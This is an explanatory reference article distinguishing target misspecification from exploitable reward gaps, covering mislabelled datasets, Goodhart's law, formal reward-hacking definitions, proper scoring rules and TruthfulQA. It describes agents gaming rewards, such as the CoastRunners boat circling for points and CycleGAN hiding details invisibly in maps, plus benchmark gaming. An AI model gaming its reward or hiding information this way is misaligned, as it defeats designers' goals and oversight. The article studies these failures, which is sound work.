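# Target misspecification and exploitable reward gaps in supervised and self-supervised learning

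## What are the two failures?

Target misspecification and exploitable reward gaps are two reasons why a machine-learning system can do something its designers did not want, even though it scored well in training. In target misspecification, the designers train the system towards the wrong thing, so even a model that fitted the training material perfectly would be the wrong model. An exploitable reward gap exists when some behaviour scores well without serving the designers' goal, and training may lead the system to that behaviour. Writers on AI safety often treat the two as one problem. Both arise because training optimises a number, which designers have to choose to stand in for what they want.

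The intended goal is what the designers want the trained model to do, whether or not they can write it down. The training signal is the number that training pushes up or down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a similar distinction using the example of a robot that moves a mug. Their "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, which here means that the mug reaches its new place in good time and nothing gets broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. They add a third level, the "revealed specification", which is how the robot behaves once it is in use. A fault in the formula may become apparent only at this third level.

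### How training works

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. In supervised learning, the network trains on a fixed set of examples, each with a label that someone has attached: a film review marked "positive", a photograph marked "crane". The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the network gave to the recorded label. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, a model gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the label is "positive", the loss is 0.36 (the negative logarithm of 0.70). If the label is "negative", to which the model gave a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.2. The loss is zero when the recorded label gets a probability of 1, and it grows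 without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The same chapter works through one step by hand. A review contains three positive words and two negative ones, its label is "positive", and a model with all its weights at zero gives that label a probability of 0.5. One step raises the weight on positive words to 0.15 and the weight on negative words to 0.1. If the annotator had mistakenly labeled this review "negative", the same calculation would give weights of the opposite sign, −0.15 and −0.1. The correction depends on the difference between the prediction and the label, and the formula has no term for whether the label is correct.

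Self-supervised learning works the same way but needs no annotator, because the labels come from the data. A language model receives the start of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and incurs a cross-entropy loss on the token that actually came next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", where the label is whatever token follows "for" in the original text.

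Reinforcement learning trains a model without labeled answers. The model, usually called an agent in this setting, acts in a game, through a robot or in a conversation, and a reward function scores the result. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Rudner and Toner treat "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms, except that designers want the loss low and the reward high. That is reasonable mathematically, but a reward only scores the answer the agent produced and, unlike a label, doesn't specify the wanted one. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

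Current language models go through both kinds of training. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, and in instruction tuning, it predicts the tokens of good responses to instructions. Preference alignment trains it towards responses that people or other models chose over alternatives. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

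Whatever the method, developers train a model on a finite set of examples and hope it does well on others. The finite-sample gap is the difference between the loss on the training set and the expected loss on fresh examples from the same source. Developers estimate this gap with a test set that the model never trains on. The test set can reveal that the model has learned peculiarities of its particular training examples, but because it comes from the same source, it shares any faults in that source.

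### A classifier that repeats its annotators' errors

Hate-speech detection provides an example of a faulty source. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. In one collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" correlated at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. The researchers trained a classifier on this collection and applied it to other tweets. It gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. In a further collection, whose users had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for White users.

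The classifier learned the association between dialect and label, and applied it even to tweets that the annotators had not marked as offensive. It flagged 46.3% of such test tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a related study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias in the same direction in all five.

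Whether the annotators were wrong is harder to establish than whether the classifier followed them. Sap and colleagues assume from the outset that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they say so. Their better evidence is a second experiment, in which separate groups of annotators rated the same 1,351 tweets. Some groups learned the likely dialect of a tweet, or received a prompt to consider the likely race of its author; a control group did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how far a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 in the control group to 0.44 in each of the others. The text had not changed, so part of the higher rating must have come from what the control group did not know. (People may also have softened their ratings so as not to appear prejudiced, a possibility that the researchers raise themselves.)

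Labels on pictures of animals can be objectively right or wrong. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked expert ecologists to check 13,450 pictures of wild animals in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. Only two of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered, nocturnal species, were correct. Almost all the rest showed domestic ferrets inside people's houses. Luccioni and Rolnick examined only the validation set, which researchers use for testing, and trained no model, but the training set has similar errors. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate that nearly a quarter of the training images labelled "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, show tigers. If the ferret pictures in the training set resemble those in the validation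 set, a network that fits its labels well will label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, and those answers will count as correct on the validation set.

Such errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes random mistakes from mistakes whose probability depends on the example itself, and judges the latter harder to fix. The worked step above suggests why. When a random error pushes the weights one way, the correct labels around it push them back, but errors in a pattern all push the same way. An experiment in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also suggests that patterned errors are worse. A model that had already learned a task on shorter strings of digits was trained further on longer ones, with some of the correct answers replaced by random numbers.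 It still did well with up to 80% of the answers corrupted. Systematic errors, which came from the output of earlier versions of the model, did more harm than random errors at a similar level of accuracy. The model had most of the skill beforehand, so the experiment does not show that training can tolerate 80% bad labels in general.

### A boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of the other failure. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing.

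The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. There it turned in a large circle and knocked over all three, timing its movement to hit them again just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than an agent could reach by completing the course normally.

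The plainest difference between the two failures is that the hate-speech classifier's fault was already present in its examples, whereas nobody had shown the agent this manoeuvre. Sap and colleagues found the link between dialect and the label "offensive" in the labelled tweets, and someone could have found it there before training. The scoring rules of CoastRunners give points for targets and don't mention circling, so someone would have had to search for high-scoring routes to foresee the agent circling in the lagoon.

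OpenAI's first suggested remedy fits this reading. An agent that learns from human demonstrations instead of a score will try to finish the course, because the vast majority of people do. Imitation would therefore fix the boat's behavior, but it would not help the classifier, which was already imitating people.

Still, the training signal departs from the intended goal in both cases, and OpenAI describes the boat race as a misspecified reward. Rudner and Toner put the boat under the same general heading as a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool belongs with the hate-speech classifier under the distinction above, because the gender disparity was already in the hiring record it learned from.

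### Specification gaming, and a false friend from statistics

What the boat did is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition covers objectives in general, so it also applies to King Midas and to a student who copies a classmate's homework for the mark. But most of the essay's AI examples are reinforcement learning agents. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

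Read literally, the definition would also cover the hate-speech classifier, which did well at its literal objective of matching the labels but did not produce the intended outcome. Few people would say that it gamed anything. The missing element seems to be a loophole, a word that Krakovna and colleagues use in their discussion but not in their definition.

A surprising solution is not necessarily a loophole either. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Nobody had shown either system its solution. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum by how well the specification captures the intent, and concede that there is no objective way to tell loopholes from desirable solutions. They also point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate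 unwanted solution where a weaker one would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended behaviour. For example, a less capable learner might never have found the lagoon.

The essay attributes these behaviours to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. It adds that the points for targets in CoastRunners made circling the optimal policy, meaning the behaviour with the highest available reward. If so, the researchers had also trained the boat towards the wrong thing, and the two failures overlap in an example that people use to illustrate one of them.

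In statistics, a "misspecified" model is usually one whose family of formulas cannot express the truth, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. The line will be wrong even if the data are accurate and the measure of fit is sound. This problem is separate from target misspecification, and Rudner and Toner set it aside in a note as "model specification". The network in the hate-speech study may well have been flexible enough to express a fair rule, but it learned a different one from its labels.

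### The cases in between

Several familiar failures of supervised and self-supervised learning don't closely resemble either the mislabelled tweets or the lagoon. The textbook section *Generalization* defines overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". A dataset artifact is a feature that predicts the label because of how people collected or wrote the data. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

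An image classifier trained on ImageNet's fish can be hard to place in either category. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the pictures across five classes of fish, including tench and sturgeon, because anglers like to pose with their catch. Suppose a network learns to recognise a tench partly by the hands around it. The labels are correct, so the network has not repeated an annotator's mistake. It gains accuracy from a clue that nobody intended, which seems closer to the boat example, but it has not searched an environment and its outputs have not changed anything. Researchers do describe such cases as exploitation. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) says that networks derive part of their accuracy by "exploiting ImageNet-specific features that humans are oblivious to". The open questions are whether that word is accurate, and whether overfitting, shortcuts and dataset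 artifacts are wrong targets, exploited gaps or something else.

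## What exactly separates a wrong target from an exploited signal?

An equation makes the two failures easier to separate. For every model that training could produce, let G be how well the model serves the intended goal and M be its score on the training signal, with losses negated so that higher is better. Then M = G + error, where the error is whatever the signal wrongly adds or subtracts for that model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this equation to study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

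An error of the same size for every model is harmless because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Target misspecification arises when the errors change which model comes first. The test for it depends only on M and G, not on the training algorithm. It is whether the model with the highest M would be the intended one, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The hate-speech classifier very probably fails this test, since more tweets labelled by the same annotators would have carried the same link between dialect and label.

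Exploitation requires a gap between the score and the goal, but it also requires an optimiser that can reach the error, so many gaps go unexploited. Whether training finds a model that scores better without serving the goal better depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how many candidates the process compares or how many steps it takes.

A reward gap can exist even when the target is right. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. In one version of the example, the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the reward function gives 1 for each room. Cleaning all three rooms gives the most reward and is what the owner most wants, so the robot has the right target. But cleaning only the attic and bedroom gives a reward of 2 and is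 worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and is worth 3. A half-trained robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms therefore raises its reward and leaves the owner worse off.

The opposite combination, a wrong target with no gap, hardly exists. If the best-scoring model is not the intended one, then it outscores the intended one (ties aside), and any optimiser strong enough to reach it can exploit that gap. This is why the boat race can illustrate both failures.

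### What selection does to an error

Suppose G is normally distributed among the candidate models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is independent of G and also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. G contributes 1 of that 1.25. Because G and the error are both normal, a candidate's expected G is therefore 80% of its M. A developer compares some number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest M.

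| Candidates compared | Expected M of the top scorer | Its expected G | Gap | Expected G of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

The error averages zero over all candidates but not for the winner, because a lucky error helps a candidate win. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles the gap between M and G for the winner, but it also doubles the winner's G. A developer who took M at face value would overestimate the chosen model by more as the search grew, but would still get a better model by searching more.

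That result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Normal distributions have light tails, so errors many times the usual size practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, a few errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of M becomes useless for G, from a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. With G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error, they prove that the expected G of the selected candidates rises to a plateau. With a power-law error, it rises, then drops sharply to the average G of candidates drawn without selection.

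The drop occurs because a large enough error can push any candidate above the threshold. With the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, a candidate with a G of 1 is 5.7 times as likely as one with a G of 0 to exceed an M of 2, but only 1.03 times as likely to exceed an M of 100. Selection at the higher threshold picks out large errors and barely depends on G. From such cases, they roughly estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, keeping less than the top 14% of candidates can already be counterproductive, and that keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, M instead becomes an excellent guide to G at the extremes.

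All of this assumes that the error is independent of G. A reader who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay that uses the same kind of sum, finds that implausible because the usual worry is that a proxy behaves differently in different domains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption in one theorem and show that expected G can fall without limit as M rises if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. This can happen even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G.

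El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation algorithm whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure assumes that the user holds to their original taste ten times as firmly as they really do. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. The version that scores highest on the measure gets 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the version that scores highest on the goal gets 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that this is a toy model, but a correlation of 0.8 would look respectable in most validation studies.

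Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more generally. With normal distributions, expected G still rises with M, although the correlation between G and M among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this case "benign". Their formula gives the 80% in the worked example. If the error had a correlation of 0.5 with G, the share would fall to 71%, and at −0.5 it would rise to 100%. They then construct a heavy-tailed case in which poor candidates tend to get the large errors, and selection drives G to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong", so the independent power-law case, which the earlier paper calls strong, is weak in their terms.

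Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward can let a language model earn very high reward while being no more useful than before. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, which is some evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice, but only for one kind of signal.

### Selection, intervention and a second agent

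In these calculations, someone picks from a list of candidates that do not react to how they are chosen. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal, and only two of them work by selection alone.

The regressional mechanism is the one in the table above, where selecting on an inexact measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. The extremal mechanism occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between readings and storm damage that held in ordinary weather will fail in a gale. The same thing happens when someone fits a simple curve to ordinary cases and then searches for extreme ones,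 where the terms the curve left out begin to matter.

The causal mechanism requires an intervention by the "regulator", Manheim and Garrabrant's term for the party that optimises the measure. The intervention changes how the measure and the goal are connected. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without improving the pupils' learning. This can happen even when the regulator has a perfectly accurate model of the original situation.

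The adversarial mechanism needs a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. An agent that knows which measure the regulator will use can also work by selection alone, favouring cases that will do well on that measure and suit its own purposes.

Training a classifier on a fixed dataset is a form of selection. Gradient descent moves to nearby parameter settings that score better, and the network's answers do not change the examples or their labels. The regressional mechanism applies here (El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law), and the extremal one can too. The causal and adversarial mechanisms need something this set-up lacks unless it comes from outside, as when people write spam to get past the filter.

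### A definition that covers almost everything

Skalse and colleagues offer what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected reward under another. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. The definition applies whether or not training would ever make that switch.

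Skalse and colleagues state their definition of reward hacking for reinforcement learning, but it also applies to classifiers if networks take the place of policies. Suppose the correct label for three examples is "positive", and a network answers "positive" whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.5. One network gives all three examples a probability of 0.51. It gets all of them right, with a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.673. Another gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. It gets two right, an accuracy of 67%, but its mean loss is 0.312, because the loss falls sharply when a correct answer becomes confident. Going from the first network to the second therefore improves the loss but lowers the accuracy.

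So cross-entropy is hackable with respect to accuracy, even in routine training. But nobody would say that the second network cheated. It made slightly different compromises, and a user who wanted well-founded probabilities might prefer it. The definition identifies pairs of measures that can disagree, but not whether anything is actively exploiting the disagreement.

Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict", and one of their theorems shows how strict it is. When policies can mix actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same reward. In a simple version of the argument, one policy is best under both functions, another is worst under both, and a weighted coin decides which to follow. Suppose some third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best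 policy under the true reward, and as good as a 70% chance under the proxy. Then a 65% chance of the best policy is better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, which is enough to make the pair hackable. For finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

The definition is also symmetric. It counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They conclude that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

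Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a narrower definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. This requirement rules out measures that nobody would have chosen. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is a short total commute. The two correlate under typical driving, but optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves commutes longer than they were at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for part of its analysis and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

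The narrower definition gives more sensible results for the earlier examples. If the base is a randomly chosen candidate, the winner among 1,000 in the table has a G of 2.90 against an average of 0, so no hacking has occurred despite the gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case does count as hacking, since measure and goal correlate at first and G then falls without limit. With the three positive examples, a network that reduces the loss as far as possible gives all of them a probability near 1 and labels them correctly, so it has not hacked anything. However, the results depend entirely on the choice of base, and a model that performs far below its potential because of a bad proxy does not count as hacking as long as it stays above that base.

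### What a good loss function guarantees

The three examples also show that the disagreement between cross-entropy and accuracy disappears near the optimum. A network that mislabels one of them gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss on that example is at least 0.693 and its mean loss over all three is at least 0.231. Any network with a mean loss below 0.231 must therefore label all three correctly.

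Statisticians have a general version of this. Developers would often like to minimise the number of mistakes directly, but that is computationally hard, so they minimise a smoother "surrogate" loss instead. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) works out when this substitution is safe for problems with two classes. Suppose that 70% of the inputs of a certain kind are labelled "positive", so that "positive" is the most accurate answer for them. A surrogate is "classification-calibrated" if, for every such percentage other than 50%, outputs that do not favour the more common label have a strictly higher minimum expected loss than the minimum over all outputs. For cross-entropy at 70%, the lowest expected loss is 0.611, at a predicted probability of 0.7. Among outputs that do not favour "positive", the lowest is 0.693, at a probability of 0.5. The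 paper proves that bringing the expected loss down to its minimum is guaranteed to bring the error rate down to its minimum if and only if the loss is calibrated.

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) bounds the excess error rate in terms of the excess cross-entropy loss, for any number of classes. If the family of models contains the best possible classifier, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. A model whose expected loss is 0.02 above the minimum can therefore have an error rate up to 20 percentage points above the minimum, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point requires an excess loss of no more than 0.00005. Real networks belong to limited families, which may have to do worse on some inputs to do better on others. The paper adds a term to the bound for this tradeoff, which can make the lowest-loss model less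 accurate than another model in the family.

Calibration guarantees the step from cross-entropy to accuracy on the recorded labels, but not the step from that accuracy to what the designers want. The hate-speech classifier went wrong at the second step, and a perfectly calibrated loss would have made it reproduce the annotators' errors more reliably. In supervised learning, a wrong target is therefore more likely to come from the data than from the loss formula.

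### Three senses of exploitation

If hackability is too broad, we can ask what an optimiser must do to count as exploiting a signal. The answers fall into three grades of increasing strength. Their names are coined for this reference and are not established terms.

Exploitation by selection is the weakest form. Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favors errors that raise the score, even though the candidates do nothing to cause them. It requires only an inexact score and more than one candidate, so practically all machine learning involves it to some degree. The regressional and extremal mechanisms belong here, as do the winners in the table.

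Exploitation by influence requires the model's outputs to change whatever scores it or the data on which it is scored. The boat's steering determined which targets it met next, and so which points it could earn. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism, except that the model under training intervenes rather than the regulator. The cobra story is closer in that respect, but the breeders knew what they were doing, which exploitation by influence does not require.

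Exploitation in the strongest sense is strategic, meaning that the model represents how it is scored and acts on that knowledge. It doesn't have to change the scorer. A student who pads an essay because they know the examiner favours long answers is exploiting the examiner strategically. High scores and strange behaviour are poor evidence of strategic exploitation, because trial and error can produce both. The boat could have learned to circle only because circling had earned reward before.

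*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, divides reward hacking differently, by where the fault lies. In some cases the score is flawed. Agents in a competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, earned points by staying on the early levels and killing monsters, and made little progress towards the goal of retrieving an amulet and returning to the surface. In other cases the score is reasonable but the environment has too few constraints. Agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator learned to "surf" on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Fixing a flawed score usually means changing what it rewards, while fixing an underconstrained environment usually means repairing the bug or adding the missing rule.

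Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and their examples support this. When some of the hiders began running away forever across an endless plain, the researchers both built walls and added a penalty for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues list the boat race among the flawed scores, but they think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course with no lagoon.

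Their division helps decide what to repair, but it doesn't determine how strong a sense of "exploit" applies. The NetHack players and the box surfers fall on opposite sides of the division, yet both are cases of influence because their actions determined the situations in which they collected reward. The hate-speech classifier also had a flawed signal, but it could only be a case of selection.

Influence does not require reinforcement learning, however. Dharna and colleagues retell a case that Chu and colleagues reported in 2017. It involved CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image. Its networks had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs, with a loss that penalised any difference. A map omits most of what a photograph shows, such as black dots on a white roof. The first network learned to hide those details in the map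 as a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second learned to read them back. Although the photographs came from a fixed collection, the first network made the images that the second received as input.

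## Does next-token prediction leave anything to game?

In pretraining, a language model predicts text that has already been written, so its predictions can't change the next token or anything after it. It therefore has no channel like the one CycleGAN's two networks shared. The model could game the loss only if some inaccurate probabilities scored better than accurate ones, and a short proof rules this out for cross-entropy.

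### Why accurate probabilities score best

Take one stretch of text and every token that could come next. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model pays −log q(x) whenever x occurs, so its expected loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when the true frequencies are p. It cannot be negative, because log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Substituting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the tokens that occur shows that the average of log (q(x)/p(x)) is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is minus that average, so it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

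Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a score is proper if its expected value is best when the prediction matches the data distribution, and strictly proper if no other prediction has an equally good expected value.

Suppose that 70% of the passages answering some question give a false answer and 30% give the true one. Different reports then have these expected losses, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

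| Probability on the false answer | Probability on the true answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.950 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |

If a model reverses the 70/30 odds to favour the truth, its expected loss is 0.339 nats higher than if it reports the frequencies. Exaggerating the majority answer also raises the loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses calculus to prove that reporting the frequencies minimises expected loss when there are two outcomes. In this example, if q is the probability the model gives the majority answer, the derivative of the expected loss is zero only where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), at q = 0.7.

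Some other scores reward distortion. If the score were the probability given to the answer that appears in the text, an accurate report would average 0.58, but putting all the probability on the false answer would average 0.70. Cross-entropy does not reward this distortion, and neither do the Brier and spherical scores, two other strictly proper rules that *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) uses to train language models. Switching between these rules would not remove the falsehood, because under each of them the best expected score comes from giving the false answer a probability of 0.7.

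The model with the lowest possible loss therefore repeats the falsehood 70% of the time when it samples its answers, and every time if it always picks the more likely answer. The target is misspecified, and as with almost any wrong target, this leaves an exploitable gap in the broad sense, because raising the falsehood's probability from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the loss and makes the answers worse. But the model gets its low loss by matching the corpus, which is exactly what the loss measures, so this example has no counterpart to the boat's lagoon.

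The frequencies also depend on the preceding text. Suppose three quarters of the passages come from forums, which give the false answer 90% of the time, and a quarter from reference works, which give it 10% of the time. Overall, 70% of the answers are still false. A model that can distinguish the two sources should assign the false answer a probability of 0.9 after forum text and 0.1 after reference text, which cuts its expected loss from 0.611 to 0.325. Better prediction makes this model more truthful after text that reads like a reference work and less truthful after text that reads like a forum.

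### Falsehoods that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) looked for "imitative falsehoods" in the models of the time. These are false answers with a high likelihood under the training text, so a model that fits the text better should give them more often. The paper distinguishes them from errors of ordinary incompetence, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the answer is 152,643). GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a better fit would help.

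TruthfulQA has 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Of these, 437 remained after a filter removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. The other 380 were written later without that filter. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" qualified.

The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest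 GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Small models scored as truthful partly because their answers said little, but that can't explain why larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version. The filter may also have selected questions that large models get wrong for reasons other than imitation. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend although nobody had filtered the questions against it. These checks make a quirk of wording an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how often the training text repeats each falsehood, so imitation is still an inference, though a well-supported one.

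The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to a human baseline. It attributes much of this to post-training, the stages after pretraining, but says that models without post-training also seem to improve with size. This last result seems to count against the imitation account. Larger models may be better at recognising that a neat question-and-answer format calls for a reliable source, as in the forum example, but nobody has shown that this explains the improvement.

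Higher scores may also have less to do with truth. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that public benchmarks end up in training sets. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a method trained on TruthfulQA data gained 7.5 percentage points, but only 1.0 when its training data came from elsewhere. Multiple-choice scores can also be high without access to the questions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) got 79.6% on the original version this way with a simple decision tree. The replacement version offers two answers instead of several, but *judging by the cover* still reaches 68.9% on it using six surface features, such as length and hedging. On the open-ended questions, which have no options to compare, the instruction-tuned model in the controlled study gave truthful and informative answers 61.1% of the time.

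### Buggy code after buggy code

Code offers a cleaner test of context because it can be checked automatically by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an experiment on Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of 158 programming problems, with mistakes such as counting one item too many. Before each problem, they showed the model three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong, and compared its success rates under the two conditions.

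Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. A better predictor should be affected more by buggy examples, since buggy code in a real file makes more bugs likely.

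The model may also have done worse because the input was unfamiliar. The OpenAI researchers think this played little part, because public code is full of such mistakes, but the explanation still deserves some weight. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four other models partial programs to complete, and their success rates fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% when the given code contained a potential bug. The paper conjectures that the models overlooked the small change or could not work around it, which would be incompetence rather than imitation.

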